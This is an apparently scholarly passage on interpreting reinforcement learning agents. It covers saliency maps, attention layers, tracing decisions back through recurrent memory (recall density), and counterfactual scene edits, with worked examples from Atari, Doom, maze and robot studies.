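When an agent's input is a stack of four frames, the experimenter must also choose which frames to blur. A moving object appears in a different place in each frame, so blurring one patch in the latest frame leaves the object visible in the other three, and blurring the same patch in all four may still miss it in some. In a first-person view, the same problem affects fixed objects when the agent turns, because the whole image shifts.

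### Grad-CAM

Gradient and blur maps work with pixels. Grad-CAM works with a convolutional layer, a part of the network that slides a small window across its input and computes the same set of features at each position. Each feature k gives a grid of activations Aₖ. Grad-CAM first finds how much each feature affects the output f on average over the n cells of the grid, then adds up the features at each cell using those weights:

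αₖ = (1/n) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one feature responds to blue and has weight 0.5 for turning left. Another responds to vertical edges and has weight −0.2. A cell on the door with activations 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A cell on a door frame elsewhere, with activations 0 and 3, gets −0.6, which the maximum turns into 0. Therefore, a landmark that makes the agent less likely to turn left disappears from the map for turning left. The researcher has to make maps for the other actions to find it.

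The choice of layer determines how detailed the map is. In the network that Greydanus and colleagues used, each of four layers halves the width and height of the grid, so the last layer has 5 × 5 cells, each standing for 16 × 16 pixels. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports that the first convolutional layer gave the best results for every agent it tested on Breakout and Seaquest. But first-layer features tend to be simple, such as edges and colours, so a sharp map from that layer reflects less of the network's later processing.

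Researchers sometimes combine the maps from many frames. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes stacking maps from whole Atari games into three-dimensional "Towers of Saliency". Stacking is useful when the game score and the paddle stay in the same part of the screen. In a first-person maze, the same pixel may show a door in one frame and bare wall in the next, so it makes more sense to combine saliency scores by object.

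Grad-CAM maps also leave a lot of room for interpretation. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) presents maps for five agents at five points in training on CoinRun, a side-on platform game. Pandev describes the DQN agent's maps as broad and those of a curiosity-driven agent as increasingly precise. But by the paper's own measurements, the DQN agent's maps cover less of the image (28.1%) than the curiosity-driven agent's (37.6%). Pandev doesn't mention repeating the training runs, so the differences may also be specific to those five agents.

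### Attention layers built into the agent

Another approach is to design the agent so that it has to select parts of the image. Mott and colleagues did this with an agent that played 57 Atari games. Its vision network turns each frame into a 27 × 20 grid, and every cell holds a key K, which describes what is there, and a value V, which holds the information to pass on. Both also contain a code for the cell's position. A recurrent network then produces four queries from its memory of earlier steps. Each query q gives every cell an attention weight and receives a weighted sum in return:

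w(i, j) = exp(q · K(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(q · K)

answer = Σ w(i, j) × V(i, j)

If there were only three cells, and their match scores with the query were 3, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the answer would come mostly from the first cell.

Attention weights are more informative here than in most networks because the decision-making part of the agent receives only the answers to its four queries, the queries themselves, its own memory, and its last action and reward. If all four queries give a cell almost no weight, almost none of that cell's information reaches the decision-making part on that step. Mott and colleagues tested this on four games by setting every weight below 10% of the largest one to zero, and the agent's scores stayed broadly similar. The agent could therefore do without the low-weight regions, but it may not have needed every high-weight one.

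They also pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a place and time where none had appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only an image and could not be destroyed, so it stayed on screen, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The weights still indicate location imperfectly because the vision network has its own recurrent layer, which can pass information between neighbouring cells at every step. A cell with a high weight may therefore hold information about something that was elsewhere a few frames ago.

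Adding an attention layer doesn't necessarily make an agent play worse. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added one to a standard agent without recurrent memory and trained five copies on each of six games. Average scores were similar to the standard agent's or higher, for example 624 compared with 618 in Breakout. The attention maps also matched recordings of human players' gaze better than chance. This doesn't show what the agent used, since an agent may play well by looking at things that people ignore.

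### Masks in the wrong place

Grad-CAM and built-in attention both produce a coarse grid, which researchers stretch to the size of the image. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that this puts the highlighted areas in the wrong place, because it treats the windows of a convolutional layer as separate tiles when they usually overlap.

Take an image W pixels wide and windows L pixels wide that start every S pixels. For a point l pixels into window m, counting from 0, their formula for the horizontal error simplifies to

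D = mS(1 − c) + l(1 − cS/L), where c = W ÷ (W + S − L)

The three convolutional layers of a standard Atari agent act like one layer with W = 84, L = 36 and S = 8. This gives c = 1.5 and D = −4m + 0.67l. The centre of the first window is at l = 18, so its mask appears 12 pixels too far to the left. For the last window (m = 6), the mask appears 12 pixels too far to the right. This error is a seventh of the image's width, enough to move the highlight from a distant door to the wall beside it.

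If the windows don't overlap, S equals L, c equals 1 and the error is zero. Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor therefore uses non-overlapping windows in its first stage, which produces the mask by giving each window an attention weight. The second stage uses ordinary overlapping windows, because an agent learns less well with non-overlapping windows alone.

They trained agents with this design on 57 Atari games, using stacks of four frames and no recurrent memory, and also tried it in a recurrent agent on a few games. The main agents did about as well as agents with an ordinary network and attention. As a percentage of human performance, their median score was probably 157% compared with 146%, and their mean score 944% compared with 955%. The paper labels the medians as means and the means as medians, but a few very high scores usually pull the mean for Atari far above the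 median.

Pham and Cangelosi report that the masks were clear and accurate in all 57 games, but they judged this by eye. The formula is a good reason to expect less displacement, but it has no bearing on whether the highlighted object affects the action. They also tested an agent trained on one game in a different game. The mask still picked out objects, which they took as a sign of reliability. However, the mask could equally be highlighting whatever stands out visually, since the agent had never learned which objects matter in the second game.

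### What changes in a first-person view

In most Atari games, an object stays roughly the same size on screen, but in a first-person view its size depends on its distance. Suppose the red box appears 4 pixels wide from across a room and 40 pixels wide from close up. With a blur of 3 pixels, the centre of the distant box keeps about a quarter of its contrast with the wall. The centre of the nearby box keeps all of it, because blurring a uniform red area gives the same red. The map may therefore mark the distant box but go blank in the middle of the nearby one, even if the box matters equally in both cases. Scaling the patch to the object's apparent size helps, and so does masking the whole object, if the simulator can supply its outline.

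A blurred patch also means something different in a first-person view. Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as uncertainty about where something is, which makes sense for a small ball on a plain background. In a corridor, the same blur may erase the line where the wall meets the floor, which helps show how far away the wall is. The blurred patch could look like fog or an opening, and the agent has probably never seen either. Its policy may then change because the scene is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost something it was using. Blurring bare wall at the same distance gives a rough measure of how much of the change the blur itself causes.

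Mott and colleagues note that blur maps can't show when an agent bases a decision on something absent from the frame. If the maze agent turns around because no box is in sight, the map has no patch to highlight.

In *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, Sobh and Darwish (2018) made gradient maps for agents playing the first-person shooter Doom. The agents had a recurrent memory and learned two tasks. In the first, the agent stands in a rectangular room and can step left, step right or shoot at a monster by the opposite wall. In the second, it can turn and walk forward, and it has to collect medical kits to survive on an acid floor. Some agents received a normal 84 × 84 image. Others received two 42 × 42 images, a coarse one of the whole view and a sharp one of its centre.

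In the shooting task, the policy and value maps were brightest around the monster. In the other task, an example map was brightest in the lower left of the image, where there were medical kits and no wall. Sobh and Darwish took this as a sign that the network had learned something reasonable. But the map can't show whether the agent was responding to the kits or to the open space, and either would look reasonable. Sobh and Darwish interpreted the maps by eye and did not check whether an untrained network would produce similar ones. The shooting task is also an unusually simple first-person problem, because the agent never turns.

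Blacking out one of the two images during play gave firmer results. The table shows the agent's remaining score, scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0% and the agent with both images gets 100%.

| Image the agent kept | Shooting | Collecting medical kits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole view, coarse | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Centre only, sharp | 41.7% | 20.0% |

The agents relied more on the whole view, especially when they had to look for kits. Part of the drop in performance may come from the black image itself, which the agents had not seen in training. Still, unlike the maps, this test measures an effect on performance.

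### Checking maps against a network with random weights

A saliency method that mostly picks out edges will highlight door frames and brightly coloured boxes because they stand out in the image, whatever the agent has learned. The map will still look convincing. One way to detect this is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the agent learned.

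Huber and colleagues applied this check to their DQN agents, using 1,000 frames from each of the four games. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer before it, and so on, and compared each new map with the original. Most methods passed. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse than the others when only the output layer was random, because its maps changed relatively little. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely solved the problem.

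Some algebra suggests why. The output layer multiplies the previous layer's activations h by weights W, so if the patch changes h to h′, the all-actions score is ½‖W(h − h′)‖². If the entries of W are random and independent, this is on average proportional to ‖h − h′‖². The score then measures how much the patch changes the previous layer, regardless of how that change affects any particular action. With more actions, the score tends to be closer to this average, so the output weights affect the map less.

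The measure used to compare maps can also mislead. A method called LIME divides the image into regions and gives each one a single score. Its maps hardly changed by one measure of similarity when the network's weights were random. Huber and colleagues think this is because that measure responds to the outlines of the regions, which stay the same for every network. LIME did well on the other two measures, which compare the scores and the overall structure.

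Jucys and colleagues ran the check on VPT, an agent with a memory of about six seconds that learned from videos of people playing Minecraft and then from reward. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps both passed. When the agent faced a tree, the maps gave more weight to the leaves than to the trunk. Passing the check rules out one kind of error but doesn't establish that leaves affect the agent's behaviour. The agent sometimes attacked a villager standing under leaves, which is separate evidence that they do. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects many claims about agents that researchers based on saliency maps, often without any such test.

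### Tracking attention during training

A single saliency map describes one decision by one trained agent. Beylier and colleagues measured how saliency changes throughout training in many agents, and they call the result an attention trajectory. Here "attention" means an object's share of saliency, not the attention weights of a layer.

Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a third unit whose relevance is 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. They added up the relevance of all the pixels belonging to each object, averaged it over 50 labelled frames, and expressed the result as a share. They used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the shares had to come from the network.

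Researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. All the agents had the same kind of network and saw the last four frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the agents' attention at first moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores rose much. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN or a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% in those trained with A2C or PPO.

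The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because the maps predicted which agents would fail. It also shows that a share of attention doesn't establish how much an agent depends on a feature, since a 20% share for the bricks occurred with no measurable dependence on their colour.

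DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that this caused the difference. When they varied the size of the store, the bricks' share in DQN agents rose from about 25% with small stores to about 60% with large ones, and agents with small stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. These results come from only three agents per setting.

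A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. When the second ball brought no reward, agents still gave it some attention, and in a later test they sometimes chose to hit it. When hitting it brought a reward, they attended mainly to it and hit it more than the other ball. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

In a third experiment, a simulated human arm had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents in each group). The researchers suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had come to rely on sensing the arm's position. But the agents with moving buttons averaged a score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others, so their extra attention to the buttons did not mean they used them well. When the researchers repeated the comparison with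 gradient maps, they found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

The four saliency methods agreed on the main patterns in Breakout and Pong, although the shares varied. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60% of their total saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put more on the objects. Beylier and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring relevance propagation. The focus on objects makes the results easier to interpret, but a map isn't necessarily more faithful to the agent because it concentrates on the objects a researcher labeled.

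The method would need some changes to work on a first-person agent. Every labelled frame has to contain all the objects without overlap, but in a maze the box is often behind a wall or out of the picture. An object's share also depends on its size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was substantially higher even before training. In a maze, the box's share would rise as the agent walked towards it because the box would look larger. A fair comparison would use frames where the box appears at the same size, and subtract the share that an untrained network gives it in those frames.

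## Tracing a decision to earlier views

Suppose the maze agent sees a blue door at the mouth of corridor A and, because of it, turns left at a junction twenty steps later. A saliency map of the junction image can't mark the door, because the door isn't in that image. The map may highlight the corners of the junction, which affect when the agent turns, but it won't explain why the agent goes left. To find the door, the researcher has to trace the turn back through the agent's memory to the earlier image.

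### Passing a gradient back through memory

A recurrent agent computes its output f from its latest hidden state, hₙ. An earlier image oₜ changes hₜ, which changes hₜ₊₁, and so on up to hₙ. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

∂f/∂oₜ = ∂f/∂hₙ × ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ × ∂hₜ/∂oₜ

The last factor describes how the image changed the memory when the agent saw it. The middle factors describe how much of that change survives each step, and the first describes how the present memory affects the output. In a real network, every factor is a matrix.

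Suppose the agent's memory is a single number, hₖ = w × hₖ₋₁ + xₖ, where xₖ measures how much blue is in the image at step k. If the logit for turning left at step n equals hₙ, its gradient with respect to xₜ is w to the power n − t. For an image seen twenty steps earlier, the gradient is 0.82 if w is 0.99, 0.12 if w is 0.9, and about one millionth if w is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues use this method to draw a saliency map for each earlier frame. For agents that estimate a value for every action, they take the gradient of each action's value with respect to that frame and combine the results. For agents with an explicit policy, they use action probabilities instead of values.

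An agent may still remember a frame even if the gradient for that frame is small. Suppose the memory stores the door as tanh(5x), where x is 1 if the door is there and 0 if it isn't. With the door in view, the stored value is 0.9999 and its gradient is only 0.0009, because the curve is almost flat there. Removing the door would still change the stored value from nearly 1 to 0. This method can therefore almost entirely miss a memory that works like a switch.

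The chain rule also follows only the path through the network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about agents in the platform game CoinRun, points out that an agent's past can also affect its present through the environment. An agent that presses a light switch changes what it sees next, even if its network stores nothing about the switch. Similarly, a maze agent's heading may record where the box was when its network does not. The gradient misses these effects because it treats later images as fixed. The draft proposes training a second network to imitate the environment, so that gradients can pass through both the agent and its surroundings. This works only as well as the second network imitates the environment, and the draft's version had visible faults even with the game's backgrounds turned off.

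### Recall density

Maps of individual episodes can mislead if the researcher happens to pick striking ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also reduce each frame to a single number and average over many episodes. For frame t, they add up the absolute gradients of the final action values Qₙ over all pixels i and actions a, then divide by the total for all frames:

gₜ = Σₐ Σᵢ |∂Qₙ(a)/∂oₜ(i)|

δ(t) = gₜ ÷ (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ)

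The recall density is the average of δ over many episodes. The table shows how to calculate δ for one four-step episode in which each image has two pixels and the agent can turn left or right.

| Frame | Gradients for left | Gradients for right | gₜ | δ(t) | δ(t) from relative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: blue door | 0.20, −0.10 | −0.20, 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1: corridor | 0.05, 0 | −0.05, 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
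| 2: corridor | 0, 0.05 | 0, −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 3: junction | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0 |

The door gets 30% of the total and the junction gets 60%. But changing the junction image raises or lowers the values of both actions equally, so it has no effect on which way the agent turns. The last column subtracts the average value of the two actions before taking gradients, which leaves only effects on the choice. The door then gets three quarters of the total and the junction gets none. Relative values or the policy version of the measure are better for questions about actions.

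Episodes vary in length, so the researchers express each frame's position as a fraction of the episode before averaging. The four frames above are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Because the densities are shares of the total, many weak influences can add up to a large share. Suppose the final frame of a 90-frame episode has a gradient of 1 and each of the other 89 frames has a gradient of 0.02. The first 60 frames then account for 1.2 ÷ 2.78, or 43%, of the total.

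### Games in two versions

A recall density is hard to judge without knowing what it should be. Wang and colleagues address this with POPGym Arcade, a set of ten simple games that each come in two versions. Both versions have the same rules and rewards, but one shows the complete state and the other hides part of it. All the games use flat pictures of a board or screen, at least 128 pixels on each side, so no agent had a first-person view.

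In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor around a grid and fires at hidden ships. The fully observed version shows the result of every earlier shot, while the partially observed one shows only the result at the cursor's current square. In Navigator, the agent must reach treasure and avoid explosives. The partially observed version shows their locations only in the first frame.

The study trained agents with seven kinds of memory: a transformer, a standard recurrent network called a GRU, and five newer designs that can process long histories faster. It used five random seeds for each. Every agent also had a direct connection from the current image to the policy, which allowed it to ignore its memory. The main experiments used PQN, which learns action values, and the researchers repeated most of them with DQN and with PPO, which learns a policy directly.

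They define two measures, both in the same units as the agent's total reward:

- Observability gap: the agent's reward on the fully observed version minus its reward on the partially observed one. A large gap suggests that the agent has trouble recovering the hidden information from memory.
- Memory bias: the agent's reward on the fully observed version minus the reward of an agent without memory on that same version. Memory isn't needed there, so the difference measures side effects such as harder training.

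The table applies these definitions to average rewards on the easiest level of Battleship. LRU, MinGRU and GDN are three of the newer designs.

| Memory | Fully observed | Partially observed | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | – |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| GDN | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.50 |

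The LRU and GDN agents lose the same small amount of performance when the game hides the earlier shots, but only the LRU agent plays well. The GDN agent plays poorly even with everything in view.

Across all the games, GDN and MinGRU earned almost the same reward under partial observation, 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's gap was smaller by 0.090 and its bias was worse by 0.091, so these differences nearly cancelled out. By these measures, GDN recovered the hidden information better but made the agent harder to train, or had some other side effect, which a comparison of rewards alone would miss.

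The gap can also be small because an agent has learned nothing. In Tetris, every agent with memory scored close to −1 on both versions, so the gap was about zero. On the hardest level of Battleship, the LRU agent scored higher under partial observation (0.60) than under full observation (0.47). The fully observed version contains everything the agent needs, so this negative gap must come from training rather than from the information available. The gap is best read alongside the two rewards used to calculate it.

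The researchers also varied memory size in Battleship and MineSweeper, with three seeds per setting. Beyond a certain point, adding layers tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the hidden state tended to reduce the gap.

### Credit for irrelevant frames

If the current image contains the complete state, the best action and its value depend on that image alone. An ideal agent's gradient is therefore zero for every earlier frame, which is the known correct result for the fully observed games.

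Wang and colleagues divided episodes into thirds and found that the first two thirds substantially affected the final value estimates in every fully observed game, even though agents don't need to remember earlier frames in these games. Some of the influential frames showed only an empty board and the traces of past actions. The researchers call this effect value smearing. It occurred with every kind of memory they tested, and again when they repeated the experiment with PPO and DQN, although the DQN repeat covered only three games. Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, because the agents' rewards had levelled off by the time they were tested.

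Some sensitivity to old frames could be accurate. A value function normally estimates the reward an agent will collect if it keeps behaving as it does now, so if the agent's future actions depend on its memory, its future reward does too. A further experiment addressed this possibility by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that an LRU agent in CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, had to estimate only its next reward. In the fully observed version, that reward depends only on the present state and action, but the agent's estimates still responded to old frames. However, this experiment covered only one kind of memory in one game.

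Sensitivity to old frames may also be harmless in ordinary play. In fully observed Navigator, the treasure appears in the same place in every frame, so an agent that reads its location from an old frame still gets the correct location. The sensitivity only matters when the old frame is misleading.

Partially observed games have no such simple standard, because a good agent has to use earlier frames. In the partially observed version of Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks that each have a 50% chance of being visible at each step. A block passes through 11 rows on its way down, so the agent has a 99.95% chance (1 − 0.5¹¹) of seeing it at least once. One agent might rely on the latest sighting of a block while another combines all the sightings, and both could play well with very different recall densities. Wang and colleagues report similar results for the partially observed games, but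 they acknowledge that mistaken credit is difficult to separate from necessary recall in these games.

### Adding noise and shuffling early frames

Spreading credit over many frames could make an agent more robust, since no single frame would matter much. Wang and colleagues tested this by recording episodes, altering an early part of each one and running the agent's network on the altered recordings. Everything after the alteration stayed the same, so any later change in the network's output had to come through memory. They measured relative action values, as in the last column of the recall density table, and checked whether the preferred action changed.

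In the first test, adding noise to a single frame sometimes changed the agent's preferred action many steps later. In CartPole, it could still do so after 50 and even 100 steps.

The image-processing layers weren't trained on noise, so a noise frame may produce an extreme response. The second test avoids this by shuffling the first few frames, so the agent really saw each frame and only the order is wrong. The agents' values and choices still changed. The examples came from Battleship and MineSweeper with an LRU memory, and from CartPole with a transformer, so the problem isn't limited to recurrent networks.

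In a fully observed game, the order of old frames should make no difference, so a change of action after shuffling is easy to interpret. With partial observation, the change might be correct. If the maze agent sees the blue door after the corridor rather than before, it has good reason to update its belief about where it is. Both tests also show what can happen in particular games, but not how often an altered frame changes an agent's action.

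### Large gradients and useful memories

Suppose two maze agents have the same recall density, with 30% of the total on the first frame. One responds to the blue door, which is useful to remember. The other has mistakenly learned to respond to the brightness of the floor, which has nothing to do with the location of the box. We can't tell the agents apart from the density alone.

A pixel map of the first frame might help, but to tell whether the agent's response is correct, the researcher also needs to know how the agent should respond. In the two-corridor example, the belief in corridor A should be 0.89 if the first image shows a blue door and 0.18 if it doesn't. The researcher can swap the first image, keep everything else the same, and measure the probability of turning left at the junction. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the door disappears, the memory is moving the policy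 in the right direction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 when only the floor gets brighter means the agent is remembering something irrelevant.

Agents can learn such errors partly because of how they are trained. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) notes that recurrent memories can be trained with truncated backpropagation through time, which passes gradients back only a limited number of steps. A frame from before the cut-off may still influence the present output, but training cannot directly correct that influence.

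An agent's memory can retain information about a frame without having learned to store it. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) describes agents whose recurrent units stay frozen while the layers around them learn. Gradients still pass through the frozen units, so the researcher can compute a recall density for these agents too. Comparing it with the recall density of a fully trained agent would help separate what the memory learned to keep from what any recurrent network would carry forward.

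### Masking recent or earlier observations

If an agent keeps past observations in its context, a researcher can remove a past image and see how the output changes. Unlike a gradient, this measures the effect of losing the whole image.

In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) traced the decisions of a language model to earlier views. The model has four billion parameters and controls a robot arm by writing code. They trained it first on example episodes and then with reinforcement learning. It receives images from a head camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, and its context holds up to twelve recent images along with text reports of what the robot did. To point at an object, the model writes the object's pixel coordinates.

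The researchers took 478 of the model's outputs from 239 episodes, 229 of which contained coordinates. They then altered the images in the context and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same coordinates. The measure is the difference in log probability for each token, or piece of text:

Δ = log p(token | original input) − log p(token | altered input)

| Change to the images | Δ for coordinates | Typical fall in a token's probability |
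|---|---|---|
| Mask the latest observation | 0.130 | 12% |
| Mask every image | 0.322 | 28% |
| Use images from another start of the same task | 0.515 | 40% |

Swapping the images had almost no effect on the rest of the code (Δ = 0.005), which suggests that the model used them specifically to locate objects. Swapping did more damage than masking, presumably because the swapped images showed objects in the wrong places.

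Masking the latest observation had well under half the effect of masking everything. Fan and colleagues reasonably infer that most of the evidence is also present in earlier images, but it doesn't follow that the model mainly uses those images when it has all of them. If a cup appears in both the latest image and an older one, masking either might have no effect, because the model can find the cup in the other, but masking both would have a large effect. The difference between 0.322 and 0.130 measures what the earlier images contribute once the latest is gone. To measure what they contribute while the latest is present, the researchers would also have to mask only the earlier images. They did remove the older history as a whole, which also made the coordinates less likely, but that history includes text as well as images.

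These results concern the probability of particular tokens, not whether the robot completed its task. A slightly different pair of coordinates might still mark a point on the cup.

### Looking at the memory itself

The methods described so far connect an output to particular images. Researchers have also examined the memory vector directly. This can indicate when an agent relies on memory, but not where the information came from.

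Greydanus and colleagues tried this with their Atari agents, whose recurrent memory had 256 units. They reduced every number in the memory by 1%, left the current image alone, and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders, they found no clear pattern.

They call these results preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. One way to check would be to shrink the signal from the current image by 1% as well. If both scores peaked together, the peak would be weak evidence that the policy was relying on memory in particular.

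Shrinking the values in an agent's memory can also fail to reveal information the agent uses. If a unit stores +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", a 1% reduction gives +0.99 or −0.99. The sign stays the same, so the agent's choice may barely change even if it depends entirely on that unit.

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, a tool that displays an agent's entire memory over an episode. Their agent played a version of Doom with a first-person view 90 degrees wide. It had to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Taking one out of order killed it. The walls, items and starting position changed in every episode, so the agent had to find the items each time and keep track of which came next.

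The agent's GRU memory had 128 units, and an episode lasted up to 525 steps. The tool shows the units' values as a heat map with a row for each unit and a column for each step, using blue for negative values and orange for positive ones. Timelines below the map show the agent's actions and which items were in view. A user can sort the units, for example by how much they change during a chosen interval, and replay the agent's view from any step.

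The heat map shows activations rather than gradients. Jaunet and colleagues argue that a network trained with modern methods is unlikely to have high activations for features it doesn't use. They also wanted to follow whole episodes, and earlier work on text had found activation patterns that lasted for more steps than the gradients covered during training. Still, a bright row shows only that a unit is active, and the agent's next action may not depend on it.

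Three reinforcement learning researchers each explored the data for about 35 minutes. One of them, who had designed the agent and the task, saw the agent enter the same dead end twice. On one visit it turned right for almost 15 steps to get out. The researcher concluded that the agent had no memory of the place, but it might instead have stored the dead end and failed to use the information.

Another researcher found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected it. The researcher also noticed that neither a saliency map nor the memory visibly responded to the blue sphere when the agent came across it too early, but both did once the sphere was the next item to collect.

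The third researcher found a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on. It seemed to record that the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, which began with no armour in view, the unit started out grey. The blue in the first episode might therefore have been a response to the red armour, which the agent was facing at the start. After checking more episodes, the researcher decided that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had collected the green one. Jaunet and colleagues treat such readings as hypotheses to test outside the tool, for example with statistics over many episodes.

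## Changing the scene to test what the agent uses

If a saliency map highlights an object, the natural next step is to change the object and see whether the agent acts differently. In the maze, a researcher can remove the blue door from the simulator, move it or repaint it. As long as nothing else relevant changes, the result is direct evidence about whether the agent's action depends on the door.

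### Turning a map into a testable claim

Suppose a saliency map highlights a blue door beside the left branch of a junction. Saying only that the agent is focusing on the door doesn't predict anything. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen recommend claims that name the salient object, what the agent has learned to recognise, and the behaviour that results. Here, the claim could be that the door is salient because the agent has learned to recognise blue doors, and that the agent turns towards them as a result. If so, removing the door should make left turns less likely, and moving it to the right branch should make right turns more likely.

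A test that removes the door might go as follows:

1. At 200 junctions from different episodes, save the full state of the simulator and the agent's memory, and record the probability of turning left.
2. Restore each state, replace the door with matching wall, and run the network for one step with the saved memory. Record the probability again.
3. Restore each state once more and remove something that shouldn't matter, such as a grey poster that takes up as many pixels as the door. Record the probability a third time.

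Suppose the average probability is 0.80 in the original scene, 0.50 without the door and 0.74 without the poster. Removing the door lowers it by 0.30, but 0.06 of that may be a response to any change of this size, which leaves 0.24. If the difference between the effects of the two edits has a standard deviation of 0.35 across the 200 junctions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.19 to 0.29.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used the same subtraction on driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they changed the meaning of the reasoning, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also compared each effect with that of blanking the cameras. For the model that responded most to changes in meaning, rewriting the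 decision moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) describes a similar design for robots, in which the task is left unchanged, edited without changing its meaning as a control, or edited to change its meaning.

Running the network for only one step keeps the comparison fair. If the agent went on to act in both versions of the maze, it would soon be in different places, and later differences in behaviour could come from what it sees there. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this problem by recording a robot model's inputs during one successful attempt at a task, then recomputing its actions at each recorded state under different instructions. The robot never carries out the recomputed actions.

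But the one-step test, like a saliency map, measures only what the current view of the door adds to the agent's memory. To measure the door's total effect, the researcher can remove the door before it comes into view and steer the agent through the same moves.

### Choosing an edit

Different edits rule out different explanations. For example, if an agent turns left whenever a door is in view, wherever the door is, removing the door would change the agent's behavior, but moving it within view would not.

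| Edit | Expected result if the agent turns towards blue doors | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the door | Fewer left turns | Whatever fills the gap |
| Move it to the right branch | More right turns | The door's distance and apparent size |
| Paint it red | Fewer left turns if colour matters, no change if shape is enough | Contrast with the wall |
| Swap it with the red box | The agent follows the door rather than the box | Two objects at once, so their effects are hard to separate |

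Atrey and colleagues classify edits by what they change. A distortion, such as a blur, changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving edit changes the game's state but keeps the relationship under study, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A "fat-hand" edit accidentally changes something else that matters, as when teleporting a first-person agent closer to the door changes its whole view.

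Editing the simulator's state avoids distorting the image, since the simulator draws the new one itself. But the edit may still create a situation the agent could never encounter. If a door vanishes between frames, which can't happen in the maze, an agent with memory may respond to the door's disappearance rather than its absence. Removing the door before it comes into view solves this problem.

Edits to real photographs are harder to get right. Manalu and colleagues edited camera images to remove objects, such as other vehicles, that driving models had mentioned in their reasoning. They rejected edits that left evidence of the object, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. The models' new reasoning no longer mentioned the removed objects, but the planned path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the reasoning. *SceneForge* (2026) presents a way to remove an object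 from a 3D model of the scene instead, so that the lighting and the newly visible background stay consistent across all cameras.

### Testing claims based on Atari maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps in practice. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all concerning Atari games.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
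|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 87% also explained what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with more direct evidence. For one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims could not be tested as written, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

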